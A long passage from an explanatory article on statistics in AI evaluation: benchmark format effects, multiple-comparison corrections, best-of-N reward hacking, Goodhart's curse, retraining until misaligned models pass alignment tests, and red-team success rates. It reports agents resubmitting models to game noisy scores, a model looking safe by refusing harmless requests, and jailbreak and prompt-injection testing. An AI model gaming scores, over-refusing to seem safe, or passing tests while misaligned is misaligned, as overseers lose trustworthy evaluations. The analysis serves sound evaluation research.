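| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, changing the test format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy when the questions were multiple-choice, scoring 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%. When the models answered in their own words, Opus did best, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Each developer could truthfully report the result from the format in which its own model won.

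These gaps can't be attributed to format alone, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could account for part of the difference. Gringras fixed the experiment's design before collecting the data but did not preregister it, and treats it as exploratory.

The method of detecting refusals also changed the results. An earlier version of the paper searched replies for refusal phrases, although the preregistration had named a model as the judge. Gringras later returned to the plan and compared the two methods on 11,622 replies. They agreed only weakly (kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. When the judge scored the replies, a drop of 28.6 points disappeared and a drop of 14.2 points became a rise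 of 3.6.

The judge may also be wrong. Its scores agreed with Opus 4.6's on 94.7% of a sample, but in a smaller check they agreed only moderately with GPT-5.2's (a kappa of 0.49), and Gringras did not have people rescore the replies blind.

The method for extracting the chosen letter from a multiple-choice response can change the score. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and taking the last answer letter in its response instead of the first raised its score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commonly used agent software, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option. The measured gap between two products was 48 points, and it fell to 15 when Gringras corrected the error.

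### What the specification curves cover

Gringras's plan listed 29 decisions that could affect the analysis. Even two options per decision would allow more than 500 million analyses. The main specification curve covers 18 of these analyses, made by combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce was significantly less safe than direct questioning in all 18.

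A wider, exploratory specification curve varied nine decisions, giving 384 analyses. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of these and was significantly less safe in 91% of those 256. The result for the critic was much less stable. The critic made models slightly but significantly less safe in the main analysis, but Gringras reports that it made them significantly safer in 74% of analyses in the wider curve, so an evaluator could have defended either conclusion.

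The main curve did not vary the answer format or the method of detecting refusals, although both had large effects elsewhere in the study. The curves also did not show the pronoun mistake, which Gringras found by reading the raw replies.

### A benchmark that measured something else

The preregistration mistakenly listed 500 factual questions about AI as a test of sycophancy, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A model can answer such questions correctly and still flatter its users. Gringras noticed the error after some data collection had begun, filed an addendum with 500 real sycophancy questions, and kept the original ones as a control with no safety content.

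Preregistration made the replacement visible, though it did not prevent the error. Without a registered plan, Gringras could have swapped the questions silently, and readers could not have told a correction from a search for a more interesting result. With the plan, they can see that the largest effect of answer format, 20 points, comes from the benchmark Gringras added late. Scores on the other two safety benchmarks changed by only 5 to 6 points.

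Gringras also published a log of nine departures from the plan, four of which later work had reversed. The others include testing a sixth model, changing the statistical model and setting the limit on reply length too low because of a configuration error. One conflict of interest remains, because Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the test software and one of the models tested. Without its results, the map-reduce effect falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the two effects of 0.8 points are no longer significant.

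### What a plan for an AI experiment has to fix

Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister experiments with AI agents as a matter of course, and offers a template. Like a plan for a study of people, it covers the hypotheses, the outcome and the statistical test. But people do not come in versions, and a researcher can't keep rerunning the same person until the answer looks right. The template therefore also asks for:

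- the exact model version and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without renaming it
- the temperature, random seeds, limits on reply length and number of retries
- the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change the behaviour
- a rule for refusals and unreadable replies
- the version and prompt of any model that acts as a judge
- the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand

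The record of earlier trials is meant to expose prompts that a researcher registered because they had already worked. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie about this, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to an unreleased model, which gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on honesty.

The template allows conditional plans. For example, a researcher might commit to giving the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. Researchers can also register a set of models and prompts, provided they report every result. This partly answers the complaint that any single combination is arbitrary.

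The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to require it, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result. A sceptic can rerun a cheap experiment with new prompts, which is a better check than any preregistered plan. But this helps only if somebody does it, and rerunning the shared code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish.

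There is little evidence yet on how well preregistration would work for AI. Vaccaro cites three comparisons from psychology as early signs that it helps, but one of them, by van den Akker and colleagues, found no difference in the share of positive results between preregistered and other studies. Publishing plans for tests of dangerous abilities could also be unwise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry with restricted access, where independent reviewers check the methods before data collection starts.

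### Comparing several models on one test

Evaluators often rank several models at once. K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so four models require six comparisons and ten require 45. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions.

| Method | Family-wise error rate |
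|---|---|
| Six uncorrected tests | 0.192 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.042 |
| One overall test (repeated-measures ANOVA) | 0.052 |

Six independent tests would give a rate of about 0.26. The simulated rate is lower because the comparisons share models, so a model that scores high by chance looks better than all three others at once. The overall test shows only whether any of the models differ, so a researcher who wants to say which is better still needs corrected comparisons afterwards.

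Mandujano Reyes then compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons, five were significant without a correction and three were significant with either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. The corrected result still depended on the choice of test. An equally defensible statistical model left only two significant comparisons, because one p-value of 0.0034 just missed the cutoff of 0.0033.

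Published leaderboards have similar near-ties. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a program that corrects for comparisons between every pair of models in a table, including pairs the text doesn't mention. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published MMLU scores, which make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By a rough calculation, all three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

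However, Chandrahas had only each model's total score. With the individual answers, a researcher could compare two models question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Such a test might find differences between some of the models that appeared tied.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends that small evaluations use corrections less strict than Bonferroni's, since all the comparisons use the same questions. One is Shaffer's method, which takes into account that some combinations of hypotheses are impossible. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo also suggests the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates how strongly the comparisons are related. The choice of correction can matter a great deal, because eight models with five prompts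 each give 780 pairs to compare.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can't make up for having too few questions. In Arawjo's example, a developer compares eight prompts on 20 questions. If the developer chooses the top scorer, it is an inferior prompt 43% of the time. A corrected analysis rules out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 questions, but in 97% with 80 questions.

Arawjo warns most strongly against treating a model's judgements as measurements. A judge that slightly favours long replies will favour whichever system writes more, and a large sample makes that bias look like a significant difference. This can happen even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In one simulation with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time.

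The remedy is to have people score a random sample of the replies, preferably at least 30 per condition, and use the judge's errors on that sample to correct the whole analysis. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data in which one writing style was better but produced shorter replies. The judge's scores showed no difference between the styles. After correction with 15 human scores per condition, the better style led by 1.43 points out of 25 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.32).

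### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

In a test for danger, a false positive might delay a safe model, while a false negative could put a dangerous one into use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends that studies of whether AI helps people do harm reverse the usual priorities and put avoiding false negatives first. It recommends planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, correcting leniently for multiple tests, and reporting p-values with and without the correction.

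A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes a test more likely to miss a real danger. A test with 95% power at the usual cutoff misses a real danger 5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises this to 21%, and one for a hundred tests raises it to 45%. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the correction for ten tests lowers the total expected harm only if fewer than about one in 360 of the suspected dangers is real.

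*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a deployment rule based on how much worse a miss is than a delay. If a miss is L times as bad, a developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If the odds start even and L is 100, the evidence must favour safety by 100 to 1. That takes at least 915 test cases if the harm rate in question is 1%, and at least 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

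A stricter cutoff is the cautious choice in an equivalence test, which reverses the usual setup. The null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher has to reject it before claiming safety, so a false positive means declaring a dangerous model safe. A developer who must pass ten such tests before release needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a model with even one of the dangers has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. The developer would need a correction if passing any one of the ten were enough.

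However, averaging across benchmarks can undermine an equivalence test. Gringras's critic scaffold passed overall, with a change of less than 2 points, but it lowered the BBQ score by about 7.5 points. A gain of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA partly offset that drop in the average. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed.

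## Is selecting or training an AI by its test score a form of multiple testing?

A safety test usually comes after a long process of selection. The developer may have trained dozens of versions of a model and kept the one with the best score. The finished product may also write several answers to each question and show only the one that another model rates highest. In both cases somebody tests many candidates and keeps a winner, so the terms of hypothesis testing carry over:

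| Hypothesis testing | Choosing an AI or its output |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A candidate answer or model |
| Null hypothesis | The candidate is bad |
| Statistical test | A reward score or alignment test, with a pass mark |
| False positive | A bad candidate passes |
| Significance level (alpha) | The share of bad candidates that pass |

If all N candidates are bad and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − alpha)^N, as with the useless pill and its twenty outcomes.

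The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. In a drug trial, random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will pass. A developer can only estimate how often a bad model will pass, using whatever bad models are available. Training also changes a model until its score improves, whereas a useless drug stays the same during the trial.

### How far selection can favour a rare output

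In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user gets the answer with the highest score from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. Suppose a single answer has probability p of being harmful. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the N answers is, so

P(winner is harmful) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The union bound applies here too, and it holds for any reward model, including one that always scores harmful answers highest. If one answer in a million is harmful, the answer picked from 1,000 samples will be harmful for at most one prompt in 1,000 on average. The bound gives little protection when harmful answers are common. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a reward model that scores harmful answers highest will pick one from 100 samples 63% of the time.

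*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the probability of each answer. An answer that scores higher than a share F of all possible answers becomes N × F^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 10, the top-scoring answers become ten times as likely and a median-scoring answer becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

Developers more often limit how far training can move a model from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, or 1.40 for ten samples. A KL limit protects less well against rare harms than best-of-N does, because it restricts only an average.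 If the original model gives an answer one time in a million, a model trained to a divergence of 1.40 could give it about 13% of the time, while the best of ten could give it at most ten times in a million.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a type of agent called a quantilizer, which limits selection directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of an agent told only to maximise the money it makes on the stock market. Such an agent would disregard whether it caused a crash.

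A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people have taken in the same situation. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if actions from the base distribution cause an average harm of c, and no action has negative harm, the quantilizer's average harm is at most c/q.

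A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same N-fold limit as best-of-N but gets higher scores. For N = 10, its choice lies at the 95th percentile on average, compared with about the 91st for the best of ten. A developer can also use it to search more widely without raising this limit. Picking the best of 1,000 answers can make a harmful answer up to 1,000 times as likely, while picking at random from the top 100 makes it at most ten times as likely. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the 1,000 answers contain 1,000p harmful ones on average, and each has at most a 1% chance of being picked.

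*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also points out that nobody has a good way to estimate the expected harm or decide how much risk is acceptable. The limit on how much more likely harm can become also multiplies over successive choices. With q = 0.1, the limit for one choice is ten times, but if an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. To keep the limit at ten, the agent would have to rank and sample whole sequences.

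### The optimizer's curse

These limits concern what a selection method can pick, whatever the scores mean. Selection also makes the scores themselves misleading, because the best score tends to overstate how good the selected model is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. The twenty models described earlier had equally noisy scores, so the top scorer was still a reasonable choice.

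When some estimates are much noisier than others, picking the option with the highest estimate can be worse than picking at random. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options about 90% of the time. That estimate averages about $99, but the option picked is worth about −$17 on average. Picking at random would lose $5 on average.

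Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior, a belief about how much such options are usually worth. In the example, the true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. Shrinkage turns a noisy estimate of 99 into about −3 and barely changes a precise estimate of 12, so the decision-maker picks a good option.

This works only if the decision-maker knows how noisy each estimate is. Someone who thought the noisy estimates had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 100 would shrink 99 only to 16 and pick the bad option.

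*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tests such corrections in practice. In each round, a model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a small set of questions, and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. In a preregistered experiment, loops that reused the same 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

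Some loops adopted a new version only if a Bayesian estimate, with a prior from a pilot study, also predicted a gain. These loops ended 2.1 points below loops that adopted whichever version scored best, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.06). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they did significantly worse, by 5.7 points. The prior for GSM8K came from a single pilot run, so a poor prior is a plausible cause.

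Shrinking the reported gains worked better. It removed most of the overstatement on average, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction is based on differences among the new versions, so it doesn't remove errors they all share, such as the error from a lucky score for the version they would replace.

A simpler method was to score the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so a developer would need several hundred unused questions to measure a small improvement.

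The same problem occurs in GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. In one experiment, it started from its own best earlier result and used 16 questions for selection. It reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Goodhart's curse

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". An AI that maximises a measure of what people want will tend to find options that the measure overrates. Even if the measure is accurate on average, a wider search covers more of its errors, and the highest score is likely to be one of them. This can happen without the AI having any wish to cheat. Training by small steps has the same effect as comparing a list of options, because it also moves towards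 whatever scores highest.

Arbital also applies the argument to the Bayesian remedy. If the prior or the estimate of the noise is badly wrong anywhere, a wide enough search will find the error. Making an AI cautious when it is unsure of an option's value has the same weakness, because its uncertainty may not match its real errors. Suppose developers tell an AI to infer human values from human brains but define the task badly. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence. Once it knows enough to apply the definition exactly, it may conclude with certainty that the definition requires giving everyone heroin, and stop treating objections as relevant.

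Maximising a flawed score does not always end badly. Arbital credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample. If true quality and measured quality follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, and its expected quality keeps rising as the search widens. This result depends on how large the errors can be, and selection can go wrong when a few candidates have errors much larger than any real difference in quality.

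To see how quickly that can happen, suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets the top score despite being only average in quality.

| Samples (N) | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
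| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Sampling more answers improves the result at first, but eventually erases the entire gain. A developer who checked the reward model on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably find no errors.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a general version of this, showing that in the worst case the winner's shortfall grows at least in proportion to √N times the reward model's typical error. This can happen because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong on a few answers. For example, a model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 may be exactly right on 99 answers in 100 and wrong by 0.5 on the other.

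### Experiments with best-of-N

In a 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the rise and fall using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate it. As they selected harder for the imitating models' scores, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same pattern using questions with known answers, so the gold score is not in doubt. They drew up to 512 answers per question from the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. With an ordinary reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

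They also tried a remedy they call caution. They trained a second network on typical answers to predict part of the reward model's internal state. Its predictions are poor when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the size of the error from the answer's score. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
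|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution largely stopped the decline on GSM8K, whose practice questions supplied the typical answers. On the other two sets, choosing by typicality alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's score, so the reward model was evidently making the selection worse. The peak figures also somewhat overstate what a user would get, because finding the best number of samples requires knowing the correct answers.

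*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible outcomes of more sampling: true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper states that, for any kind of true quality, it can change direction at most once as sampling increases. For best-of-N, this is guaranteed only if true quality also changes direction at most once as the reward score increases. If quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, it can change direction twice as sampling increases. The paper proposes estimating the best number of samples from a set of answers whose true quality is known, and stopping there.

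How far selection can usefully go also depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles the earlier limit on the maximum of m random draws, σ√(2 ln m). M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Selecting among many more than 2pM candidates cannot raise the limit and may lead to answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

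They tested this with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the gold standard. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger ones.

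A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same high score may still track true quality well across many prompts, but here it has to pick at random, and the expected quality of its pick is 0.74. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in training. Judges that reasoned before scoring were more accurate on fixed test sets than judges that scored immediately, but that advantage usually reversed when the researchers used the judges' scores to train a model.

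### Retraining until a model passes

Some alignment researchers argue that whether a test influences training matters more than how many models a developer tests. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, one that pursues the goals its developer intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

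The developer could train a model using a randomly chosen idea and test it only at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and starts again with another random idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and it takes five or six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

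Alternatively, the developer could penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. A misaligned model needs only a small change to avoid the penalty, and training will probably produce that change before it produces alignment. Nearly every model would then pass, but the chance that a passing model is aligned may stay at about 10%. This figure is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% figure follows from the arithmetic.

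In this example, half of the passing models are misaligned whether the first pass comes on the first attempt or the twenty-second, so testing many models at the end does not make a pass less trustworthy. This share is comparable to a false discovery rate. The chance of at least one false pass, which corresponds to the family-wise error rate, grows with the number of attempts. If none of the ideas works, each attempt still has a 10% chance of passing, so 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one passing model, and any model that passes is misaligned.

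Critics of the argument object that a developer's ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. They come from the same research community and share many assumptions, so perhaps a fair number work or perhaps none do. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 10% of the ideas work and that none do. A long run of failures is then evidence that none do, and the number of attempts matters after all:

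| First pass comes on attempt | Chance of alignment if 10% of ideas work | Chance of alignment if it is equally likely that none work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 50% | 22% |
| 22 | 50% | 10% |

A developer who reports only the model that passed withholds the information needed to tell these cases apart.

Low base rates are another objection. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A stricter test helps a great deal. If the developer in the original example required models to pass two tests, each as accurate as the original, the chance that a passing model is aligned would rise from 50% to 90%, though finding one would take about eleven attempts instead of five or six. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if a misaligned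 model can pass both with the same trick.

Real developers also usually try ideas similar to those behind earlier models that scored well, so the test starts to influence the models even if nobody uses it in training. In theory, this adaptive reuse makes benchmark scores unreliable, and it puts ordinary development somewhere between random retraining and training against the test. Defenders of testing at the end reply that such overfitting has usually been mild in practice, as the record of older benchmarks suggests.

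The opposite reply is that training against a test can be worthwhile, because it may also increase the share of aligned models. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds. If training against the test makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1 and the test provides no information. Training against the test is still better for the developer if it makes more than half of the models aligned. This might happen if the developer applied the penalty before the model could fool the test. Retraining is also of little use to a developer who can afford only one training run, because that run has an 82% chance of failing the test.

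Neither rule is right for every test, but they have different drawbacks. A developer who trains against a test can no longer use it to find out whether the training worked. The developer can still find out by keeping at least one good test that is used neither for training nor for choosing ideas.

### A search with a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this arrangement on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, received scores on three to five benchmarks, and could read one another's results, so the search was highly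 adaptive.

The agents never saw the test questions, and their combined score was zero if a method failed to improve on any one of the benchmarks. Each behaviour also had a hidden benchmark that the agents could not optimise. Finally, the researchers used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. They audited whichever of the leading methods had the best hidden-benchmark score. The hidden benchmark was therefore used to select that method, so only Petri remained as an independent test of it.

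According to Chen and colleagues, the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. The best method for each closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores, a problem the researchers acknowledge for their comparison with human proposals. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would exceed its true score by about 9 points on one benchmark. Combining several benchmarks reduces the error.

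Luck of that size cannot explain the main result. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the method chosen for the audit did better under Petri in almost every comparison. The Petri results are the stronger evidence because Petri shares no scenarios with any of the benchmarks, whereas some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection as the visible test.

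The number of benchmarks the agents could see made a large difference. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that agents were scored on in the main study, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three other teams each optimised one benchmark for refusing harmful requests. All improved their score on it, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero.

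Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions in the rankings for two of the behaviours. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all of the improvement. We would expect this if the winner's lead over a middling method came mostly from luck or from quirks of the benchmarks. But four methods for each behaviour are too few to rule out a gradual, real improvement towards the top.

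Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described the process as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

A pass mark that allows for noise can also accept methods that damage the model. The researchers rejected a method if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but this check detected only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times.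 Together, the results show a clear loss that the separate checks missed.

In further experiments, agents optimised the Petri score itself. They spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 partly by refusing harmless requests, and the researchers rejected it under a rule they had set in advance. The best submission that obeyed the rule scored 21.6. Without the rule, the search would have selected a model that exploited a known weakness of safety tests, which is that a model can look safe by refusing to help. The rule covers only the weakness the researchers had anticipated, and Petri could no longer provide an independent check for others because the agents were optimising its score.

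## What can a red team's successes and failures prove?

The Petri audits are an automated form of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers and researchers use red-team results to argue that a particular failure exists, that one system fails more often than another, or that a system is safe. The number of prompts the testers tried matters differently for each claim.

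### Showing that a failure exists

Suppose a red team sends a model 10,000 prompts, and one of them makes it reveal another user's password. If the model reveals the password again when the team resends that prompt, the flaw is real, however many prompts the team tried before finding it. The team therefore doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 prompts. The long search shows only that such prompts are rare.

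A correction for multiple tests protects against findings that chance alone could produce. Testers who can repeat a failure have better protection, because they rerun a single prompt that they picked before seeing the new output. Likewise, physicists needed no trials factor when they looked for the 750 GeV bump in new data.

A stricter threshold would also do harm here that it doesn't do in genetics. When geneticists adopt one, spurious associations drop out of the literature, which solves the problem because those variants never had the effect. Geneticists miss some real associations too, but they can find those later in a larger study. If the red team adopted a stricter threshold and left the password prompt out of its report, the model would still reveal passwords, and an attacker could find the flaw.

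Testers still have to confirm that the model failed. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that searched outputs for a harmful phrase and reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the phrase. The paper estimates that this kind of matching flags about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the flagged outputs are real successes. Repeating the prompt would not expose the mistake, because the program would flag the next refusal too.

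Somebody therefore has to read the output or check its effects. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, counts an attack as successful only if it had the intended effect, not if the agent merely read the malicious content. Two automated judges matched manual inspection in 94% and 98% of cases, in samples split equally between judged successes and judged failures. Every error was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the judged successes in those samples were false.

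The testers also need a clear definition of failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten prompts about political activities that another team had used as examples of harmful requests. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, the stated standard, in only one case. Seven cases were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so answering those two would not count as a failure, however reliably a model did it.

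### Comparing success rates

The password prompt shows that the model can fail, but not how often it fails or whether another model fails less often. To find out, researchers usually compare attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates in many published comparisons measure different quantities.

A one-shot rate is the share of prompts that succeed when the model answers each one once. A best-of-K rate counts a prompt as successful if any of K answers succeeds. If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the best-of-K rate is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same formula applied to the useless pill and its twenty outcomes, but here the successes can be real. With a 1% chance per answer, the best-of-392 rate is 98%.

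Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own red-teaming method and 31% for an established one. They counted their method as successful on a prompt if any of 392 answers succeeded, but the established method got only one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

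They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the method from the effect of counting. Huang's team had varied the sampling settings, which control how random a model's answers are, and had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 prompts and 49 settings, and collected 49 answers to each prompt at each setting, or 240,100 answers per model. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% at all but the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate climbed as the answers became more random. (The smaller chat version's one-shot rate rose more noticeably.)

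The one-shot rate and the best-of-K rate can diverge because the best-of-K rate depends on how successes are spread across prompts. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed at one setting and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every prompt succeeds one time in five at another setting, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In the experiment, making the settings more random lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others, which moved the model from something like the first pattern towards the second.

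A new method therefore has to do better than repeating the same prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the smaller chat model 160 unaltered prompts from another study, 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of 17 methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

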